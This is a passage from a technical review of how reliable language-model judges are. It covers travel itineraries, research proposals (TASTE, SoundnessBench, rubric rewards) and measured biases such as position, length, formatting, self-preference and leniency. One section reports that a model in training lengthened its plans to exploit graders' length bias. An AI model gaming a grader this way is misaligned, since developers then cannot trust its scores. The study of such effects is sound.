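Reviewing a judge's explanations is faster than rating everything from scratch, and it can reveal that the judge has misread the timetable. But people approve of many verdicts they wouldn't have reached themselves. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with raters on 66% of first-turn votes, ties included, and that raters found its reasoning reasonable in 75% of disagreements. If people also approve every verdict they agree with, they would approve about 92% of verdicts (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.75), even though their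 own votes would differ on a third of them.

Other benchmarks use judges that have been checked less. *TripTailor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to evaluate the quality of itineraries for 3,848 requests in 40 cities. In its comparison of travel benchmarks, *TripScore* lists no expert validation for *TripTailor* or for the two other earlier benchmarks that use a language model to evaluate quality. Their judges may be good, but a developer can't tell from the scores whether travellers would also prefer a planner that scores slightly higher.

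### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the difference arises because one result is an accuracy and the other is a kappa. An accuracy of 60% on a choice between two options corresponds to a kappa of about 0.20 if each option is right equally often. That is still far below 0.82, so something else must explain the rest of the gap.

Removing broken plans makes a judge's task much harder. In *TripScore*, GPT-5.4 produced a feasible itinerary for about 76% of the requests with listed preferences, and Qwen3-32B for about 40%. If their failures were independent and each pair had one plan from each model, 55% of pairs would contain exactly one feasible plan and 30% would contain two. Suppose people always prefer a feasible plan to a broken one, and the judge always spots the broken one but agrees with people on only 60% of pairs in which both plans work. The judge would then agree with them on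 86% of pairs with at least one feasible plan. The extra 26 points would come from spotting broken plans, which a program can do. Cheng and colleagues did not filter out invalid plans in their group-chat study, where at most 12% of any model's plans were valid.

Spreading out the quality of the plans has a similar effect. Suppose a judge rates 100 plans and is one star off on 32 of them, too high as often as too low. In one set, people have given 20 plans each rating from one to five. In the other, they have given 50 plans four stars and 50 plans five. If the judge's errors are independent, the results are as follows:

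| | Ratings spread from 1 to 5 | Only fours and fives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.32 stars | 0.32 stars |
| Weighted kappa (linear) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Pairs with different human ratings that the judge orders correctly | 87% | 46% |
| Pairs that the judge ties | 12% | 44% |
| Pairs that the judge orders wrongly | 2% | 10% |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes in both sets. In the first, most pairs of plans are two or more stars apart, so a one-star mistake rarely changes which plan the judge ranks higher. In the second, no two plans are more than one star apart. The 100 itineraries that Nimasha and colleagues designed to vary are more like the first set, while capable models' itineraries that have passed a feasibility gate are probably more like the second.

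The two studies also used different judging tasks. It is easier to decide whether a plan reflects a written profile than which of two good plans is better, and the experts had no profile-matching scale to keep them to the same criteria. Nobody has tested one judge on both tasks with the same plans, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

### Choosing between two workable plans

A planner that has already discarded its infeasible drafts faces the same kind of choice as the *TripScore* judges. Suppose two drafts for Venice both include vegetarian meals and fit the opening hours, but one leaves Sunday morning free and the other has shorter visits on both days. If a judge picks one, the closest available evidence suggests that most experts would make the same choice 54% to 60% of the time, which is four to ten more matches per 100 families than a coin toss would produce. The judge is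 worth using if the planner has to choose and has no better basis for choosing, but this level of agreement is too low to justify calling the winner "the most relaxing plan".

Letting pointwise judges abstain when they score both plans equally doesn't improve their accuracy much. They were right on 55% to 62% of the remaining pairs.

Giving the judge an easier choice would probably help more. If the planner drafts five itineraries that deliberately range from packed to very gentle, even a moderately accurate judge can usually reject the most hectic ones. When two similar drafts remain, the planner can show the parent how they differ, such as a free morning in one and an earlier finish in the other, and ask which the family would prefer.

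A judge is more useful to developers comparing planners than to a family choosing one plan, because its errors on individual plans partly cancel out over many trips. *TripScore* compared GPT-5.4 with four versions of the smaller model Qwen3-14B, one as released and three with extra training. On requests with listed preferences, experts preferred GPT-5.4's itinerary to those of the four versions in 70%, 55%, 50% and 48% of comparisons. The hybrid score gave 73%, 59%, 52% and 46%, which puts the four versions in the same order. *TripScore* kept only pairs on which all three experts agreed, so these comparisons were easier than the ones behind the 60%.

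## Judges tested on research plans

Pairs of travel experts made the same choice between two itineraries about 72% of the time. Researchers who compare research proposals can agree much less often. A program can check whether a proposed project fits its budget and deadline, but the project's importance and tractability (whether the team could realistically finish it) are matters of judgment, and it may take years to find out who was right.

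Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement in *TASTE* before testing any judges. They asked AI safety researchers to rate short proposals in their own field. When the researchers worked alone, two of them preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then discussed their differences in pairs, and a language model sorted 129 of the disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of cases, the two researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Misreading the proposal caused 17%, and not knowing about earlier work caused 9%. A judge that reads carefully and knows the literature could avoid the last two problems, but it could not settle the first two from the text of a proposal.

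### Finding pairs that researchers agree on

Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals with a reasonably clear winner. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. After filtering, 45 questions remained, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each, for a total of 135.

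Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals, four to each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from one (typical of a language model) to five (as good as a full-time safety researcher's), and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion:

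| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, required both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Discussion without the filter did not help. It may have helped the confident researchers, whose agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but those figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the difference is little more than one standard error. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which is some evidence that discussion helped.

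Researchers were strongly confident in fewer than one in five of the comparisons they made after discussion. For the rest, one researcher's preference did not predict another's. The same problem arose in a side experiment that compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in quality.

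The team kept pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The two proposals in a pair did not always answer the same question. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

To estimate how well an expert would do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time, ignoring ties. Other ways of trimming the repeated proposals would have given figures between 70% and 82%. The team could check agreement directly on 50 pairs, where another researcher had scored both proposals, and found it was 83%.

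Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a judge mainly has to predict what those two people like. The researchers had 90 minutes alone with each batch of 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion. The commenter also thought the models had too little to work with, since they wrote little and apparently could not search the web.

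### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' rubric and asked them to predict which proposal the researcher had scored higher. They showed each model every pair in both orders, with and without the motivating questions, and averaged its answers. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, at 41%. The 19 models averaged 52%.

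With 92 pairs, the accuracy of a judge that guesses at random has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points. Fable 5 is about two standard errors above chance, which would be fairly convincing if it were the only model tested. But if 19 judges all guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. Many of the pairs also share a proposal, so they provide less information than 92 independent pairs would.

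There is better evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. When the team let it reason for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60% in one test and from 46% to 58% in another, where it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both tests. On the 52 pairs without any of the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62%, and human experts scored an estimated 70% or so. The gap between people and the best model may therefore be smaller than the 17 points on the full set.

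Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. The three highest-scoring models all came out in June or July 2026, but so did Claude Opus 5, which scored 51%, and the three versions of GPT-5.6, which each scored 48%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%.

Baig and colleagues also varied what the judges were told. Some prompts included the rubric, and some included examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments:

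| Judge | Neither | Rubric only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The rubric helped all five of these models, though some only slightly. Adding examples to it improved Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 worse. Kimi K3's 66% is the highest score in the study and is hard to attribute to luck, but it may not reflect good judgment about research. The judges' explanations show that they often used the examples to infer simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules can raise a judge's score when two people supplied most of the labels, but would help little with a different panel.

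Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected the results. When the prompt asked for the model's own opinion instead of a prediction of the researcher's score, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. If a developer tried several prompts on 92 pairs and kept the best one, its score would probably be partly due to luck.

### The order of the proposals and the question behind them

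Many of the judges were sensitive to which proposal came first. Swapping the order changed the probability that Qwen3.7-Max gave to a proposal by 25 percentage points on average. Some of that change was inconsistency unrelated to order, since repeating the question in the same order changed the probability by 16 points. Fable 5's probabilities changed by only about four points in either case. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the team had averaged the two orders. Averaging removes the preference for a position, but it can't show which proposal is better if the model chose by position alone.

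The other main fault was that judges put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its motivating question. The rubric instruction for the researchers, which the judges also saw, was not to focus on this, because all the proposals answered well enough. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the judges' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions were different.

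With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions but 31% of the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised its score on the 18 pairs to 47%. Across five leading models, hiding it raised accuracy on those pairs by an average of 17 points and left accuracy on the other pairs unchanged. The size of the effect is uncertain because a score on 18 pairs has a standard error of about 12 points. However, nearly all of the 19 models did better with the question hidden.

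A trip planner also compares drafts written for the same request, but the quality of a draft depends largely on how well it answers that request, so the judge needs to see the family's message. The result is still relevant when a developer wants the judge to ignore something, such as the price of a trip that is already within budget. Leaving the price out of the prompt may work better than telling the judge to disregard it.

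The judges may also have given too little weight to novelty, even though they could recognise it. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' own preferences. A developer might therefore make a judge more accurate by having it rate novelty as a separate rubric item and giving that item more weight. The team noticed this pattern after the fact, so it still needs to be confirmed on new pairs.

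### Rubrics extracted from published papers

*TASTE* needed many hours of researchers' time to produce 92 labels. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, avoided most of that work by taking their criteria from existing papers. They wanted to train a model to write better research plans and needed a judge to score its plans.

For each paper, the language model Llama 4 Maverick wrote up to three research goals, each describing the problem the original researchers faced but not the solution. It also used the full paper to write 15 rubric items for each goal that a good plan should satisfy. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to ten items and kept the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning part of the collection has 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing. Other parts draw on medical papers and on recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

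One goal is to find a way to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as that the process be fully automatic. The others cover things that aren't in the goal, such as knowing when to stop revising. Only the grader sees the rubric, which makes grading much easier than writing the plan, so even a fairly weak model may be able to grade usefully.

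The grader was a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, the model being trained. It did not simply answer yes or no to each item. It found the part of the plan that dealt with the item and listed which of seven general guidelines that part violated. The guidelines require, among other things, a specific solution, a justified rationale and no overlooked flaws. If Vᵢ is the list of violations for item *i*, the item counts as satisfied only when Vᵢ is empty, and the plan's score is

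S = (number of items with Vᵢ empty) / 10.

A plan that mentions "a process for deciding when to stop" without describing one would fail that item for vagueness. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that this method gave better-grounded scores than asking directly for a verdict or a number. They also found that plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan touches on more items and judges tend to favour length. They therefore penalised any plan over a strict length limit, but did not limit how long the model could reason beforehand.

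Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and checking rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals, and they considered 84% of the rubric items necessary. The 70% preference rate is good evidence that the judge's scores favored better plans on average. It doesn't show how often the judge scored individual plans correctly, because a model can still learn something useful from thousands of noisy scores if the errors are not all in the same direction.

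The 84% figure also means that one or two items in a typical list of ten are doubtful. Some items seem to come from the solution the original researchers chose. In the example about software tools, one item requires trial and error that imitates how humans learn to use a tool. A plan that used a different but equally good method would lose a point, just as a restful weekend at the Lido loses points when compared with a reference plan built around cafés.

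For other subjects, Goel and colleagues had a jury of leading models grade plans with the same kind of rubric. Training raised the plans' scores by a relative 12% to 22%, including in medicine. These gains are weaker evidence than the experts' preferences because training had rewarded the model for satisfying rubrics. Higher scores show that the model learned to satisfy them, but an item that is wrong in the training rubric is probably wrong in the jury's rubric too.

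### Spotting an unsound plan before anyone runs it

A rubric of this kind requires a paper that has already solved the problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested without such a rubric whether a model could tell, from a hypothesis and an experimental plan alone, if the experiments could test the hypothesis. A plan fails if, for example, it compares a new method with the wrong alternatives or lets test data leak into training.

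They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers give a separate score for soundness. They kept papers on which the reviewers were confident and gave similar scores. They counted papers with an average of three or more as sound and those with two or less as unsound, and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each proposal in nearly the original wording, leaving out the results. The final set contains 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

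Twelve models judged each proposal twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one that told them to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table shows how often some of them approved proposals of each kind:

| Judge | Standard: unsound approved | Standard: sound approved | Strict: unsound approved | Strict: sound approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
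| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The judges approved about three-quarters of the unsound proposals with the standard prompt. The strict prompt led them to reject nearly two-thirds of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. On average, the judges were no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones with the strict prompt. Their balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds equal weight, was 58.2%, compared with 58.9% for the standard prompt.

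Some models' errors came largely from where they set the threshold for approval. Claude Opus 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 62.7% with the standard prompt and 69.3% with the strict one. A developer could also combine the two verdicts into three grades: approved by both prompts, approved only by the standard one, and rejected by both. If every proposal that passed the strict prompt also passed the standard one, a random sound proposal would get a higher grade from Opus 4.6 than a random unsound one about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. These grades would help decide which proposals a person should read first, but not which to reject automatically.

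The labels are imperfect because the ICLR reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, so a low score may reflect careless execution of a plan that looked fine beforehand. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' extra information evidently doesn't fully explain the models' optimism. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't measure how often researchers agree with each other, and it is unclear how much better a person would do than the models.

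### Different targets, different winners

A proposal can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose a team plans to repeat a well-known experiment with excellent controls. *SoundnessBench* would count the plan as sound, and it would score highly on a rubric taken from the original paper because it does what the original researchers did. The researchers in *TASTE* would probably mark it down, since their rubric penalised work that added nothing to what others had published.

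Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance between the two kinds of error of any model under the strict prompt in *SoundnessBench*, but it scored 45% on *TASTE*, the second-lowest result of 19. The margin of error on that score is about ten points either way, so its real accuracy could be a little above chance. Even so, its record on soundness would give a developer no reason to expect it to share researchers' taste.

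*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different skill, designing experiments. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best expert attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). These models could correct a bad idea after seeing it fail, whereas a judge of proposals has to decide before seeing any results.

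Some researchers test judges against papers' later success. *TastyBench* had a judge compare the core approaches of 38 papers on training language models, then checked the resulting ranking against the number of citations each paper had gained per month. Using citations avoids the need to recruit a panel, but citations also depend on who wrote the paper and how fashionable the subject was, neither of which makes a plan better.

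The choice of project can also affect judgments of a plan's quality. In most *TASTE* pairs the proposals answer different questions, so a researcher may prefer one just because its subject matters more. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues avoided this by collecting four one-page plans for each of eight projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. For each project, human researchers wrote one plan, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek wrote the others. Comparing these plans is closer to a family comparing drafts of the same Venice trip, but with only eight projects, a single unusual one can noticeably shift the results.

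## Biases and inconsistencies of judges

Many of the research judges in *TASTE* changed their choice when two proposals swapped places. Researchers can detect this fault without human ratings, because the order of two plans can't affect which one is better, so at least one of the judge's verdicts must be wrong. They look for other faults by changing the formatting, the padding or the wording of the instructions and checking whether the verdict changes.

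### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on paired answers from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, each labeled with the objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows seven of the judges, and its last three columns are for MT-Bench. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 0.5.

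| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Agreement with itself (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
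| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Chance agreement explains only about half of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people on 84.9% of untied comparisons, which would give a kappa of about 0.70 if the two answers were equally common, but its kappa was 0.51. The rest of the gap comes from comparisons that people called ties, which the raw figures leave out and the kappas evidently include. A judge with 85% agreement may therefore still be poor at recognising that two itineraries are equally good.

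The ranking of the judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Part of the reason is that the strongest judges were only modestly better than the weakest on MT-Bench, where all kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so a small difference can move a judge several places. Choosing the more relaxing itinerary is more like MT-Bench than JudgeBench, so a high score on mathematics and coding is little reason to trust a judge's assessment of pace.

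Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time but had the largest position bias of any judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination to a lesser degree. Both were among the most biased judges in the study, so checking only whether a judge repeats its verdicts can miss bias. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, so some of these models may do better in normal use.

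### Position in the prompt

Position bias and the share of changed verdicts measure different things. Swapping the answers changed 18% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts, but the model had little overall preference for either position, probably because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and never declares a tie, its position bias can't be more than half that share. Qwen 3 8B's published bias is about twice this limit, so ties or some other feature of the calculation must have inflated it.

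Whether a judge favours the first or second option can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs. When the article came after them, it more often favoured the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

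Differences between prompts may explain why studies of the same model find opposite position biases. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) and the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). A developer therefore has to measure the bias with the prompt the system will use. If that prompt starts with the family's request, the judge may favour the Venice itinerary that comes straight after it.

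### Length, useful or padded

A judge has a length bias if it prefers a longer plan when the extra words add nothing. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a clear preference for longer answers in three of five models. All five are also in the 21-judge study, so the conflicting results can't be due to newer models.

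Norman and colleagues used real MT-Bench answers, where the longer one may be better or worse, whereas Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and the judges correctly preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time.

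The near-zero correlations are hard to reconcile with what people chose on MT-Bench. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found in *JudgeSense* that human voters picked the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that matched those voters 85% of the time would pick the longer answer at least 55% of the time, which should produce a visible correlation. Zarei and colleagues, for example, measured a correlation of 0.16 when the longer summary won 57% of the time. The 21-judge study is therefore weak evidence that judges ignore length, and Soumik's pairs are better evidence that some judges reward padding.

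Extra words in a plan can be useful, like a note that the boat stop has a ramp for the pushchair, or empty, like a sentence about the timeless magic of the lagoon. A developer can test whether a judge distinguishes the two by adding empty sentences to some itineraries and removing useful details from others. A good judge would give the padded itineraries the same score as before and lower the score of those missing useful details.

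### Formatting and confident tone

Style bias is a preference for how a plan looks or sounds when the content is the same. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale as the length scores, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The human figure is rough because one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed on only about half the pairs. The bias was weakest for creative writing and strongest for technical and factual questions, where headings may help.

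A judge might prefer an itinerary with bold times and bullet points to the same plan written in paragraphs. The simplest solution is to have a program put both into the same format before the judge compares them.

Soumik did not test confident wording, such as a promise that the family "will return completely refreshed". Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, offer indirect evidence that some judges credit an answer for sounding right. They replaced the question and its picture with blanks, so the judge had nothing to check the answer against. Gemini-3-Pro lowered its scores by 99% of the possible amount, but GPT-5.1 lowered them by only 20%.

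### Preference for a judge's own model family

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own text more highly than the quality deserves, and family preference if it does the same for text from related models. One proposed cause is that models tend to write text to which they assign high probability, and judges tend to favour such text. How often a judge picks its own plan is not enough to measure self-preference, because it also depends on the quality of the plans. For example, Claude should pick its own Venice itinerary if that itinerary is the most relaxing.

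*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Its main measure is

D = (average rank from the other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer).

If the other judges rank Claude's itinerary third on average and Claude ranks it first, D is 2. Since all the judges rank the same itinerary, its quality cancels out. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead looks at cases where the judge's own answer was worse, and compares how often the judge votes for that answer with how often it votes for a similarly bad answer from another model. Without that comparison, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad would look biased.

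Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. They rescaled the scores to remove differences in harshness between judges, then differences in quality between captioning models. All 12 models still rated their own captions relatively highly, and LLaVA-1.5 also favoured other LLaVA models. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Self-preference evidently depends on the models and the task, so a developer can't assume it is either large or absent.

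Measures like D also use other models as the standard. If every model rates polished itineraries higher than families do, D will be zero even though all the judges are wrong. In U-Define, GPT-4 both wrote and judged all three drafts, so self-preference could raise all their star ratings but would not favour one draft over another.

### Leniency and bunched scores

Judges can be lenient, scoring higher than people do, or severe, scoring lower. Four of the five judges in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) were more lenient than human experts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), most judges were more severe. On Brazilian exam essays marked from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average difference from the human marks ranged from +30 for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another collection of essays, the average scores of two trained human raters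 differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

A developer who switches judges can mistake a difference in leniency for a change in quality. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemma-4-31B gave higher average scores than four other judges on all five criteria. If a developer replaced Gemma with one of those judges, an unchanged trip planner would seem to have got worse.

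Judges can also bunch their scores toward the middle. The essay judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Some of this would happen even with a perfect judge, because some essays received extreme human marks partly because their rater was harsh or lenient. But a judge that bunched its scores severely would give a gentle weekend plan and a frantic one nearly the same rating.

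### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A judge can change its verdict when the developer rewords the instruction. It can also do so when the prompt stays the same, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the two effects with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge answered two wordings of the same question and answered one or both again unchanged. They measured the effect of rewording by how much less often a judge gave the same verdict across the two wordings than when one wording was repeated.

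Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. The drop was 5.7 points when they decided whether statements were true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage. Models from one company tend to behave alike, and after the researchers accounted for this, only the drops for coherence and truth were clearly above the two points they considered meaningful. When they grouped the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one point on the scale.

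Changing the question about the family's trip from "How relaxing is this trip?" to "Rate how relaxed the pace is" could lower the rating from four stars to three. A developer should keep the wording fixed, and test several wordings before relying on a small difference in stars. A small drop in agreement after rewording can mean that the judge's ratings were already inconsistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement with itself on coherence fell only about five points, but it gave the same rating to an identical prompt just 67% of the time.

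### Circular preferences among three plans

A judge's preferences are circular if it prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures the share of groups of three that are circular. If a judge chose by coin flip, 25% would be circular on average, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts for each group are circular. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

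Many circular preferences probably come from position bias. Zarei and colleagues kept only the groups of three in which swapping the order never changed the winner, and at most 1.7% of those were circular. However, this filter left as few as 117 of 800 groups.

A circle can also come from sensible criteria, as *Voting with the Graph* (2025) acknowledges. Suppose a judge prefers whichever Venice plan is better on at least two of three points:

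| | Rest | Ease of walking | Spare time before bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | best | worst | middle |
| Plan B | middle | best | worst |
| Plan C | worst | middle | best |

Suppose a judge compares a family's holiday plans two at a time on rest, spare time and walking, and picks the plan that is better on two of the three. Plan A beats B on rest and spare time, B beats C on rest and walking, and C beats A on walking and spare time. If the judge compares A with B first and the winner with C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins. The family's holiday therefore depends on the order of comparisons. Scoring each plan separately on the three points avoids this inconsistency, but somebody has to decide how much each point matters.

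Circular preferences are more common when plans are similar. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence of this for items close in quality, and *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links circular preferences to smaller models and subjective tasks.

### Swapping, reasoning first and controlling length

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial attractions. "Swap" means running both orders and calling a tie if the verdict changes. "Combined" means swapping the order and also asking for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. The figures are percentages of agreement with the human labels:

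| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning first | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
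| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Swapping helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, largely because of ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties, while four of the five plain judges called only 3% or 4% ties, so the extra ties from swapping brought them closer to people. In LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake. For a trip planner, a tie is useful if the system then asks the parent, but not if it picks at random.

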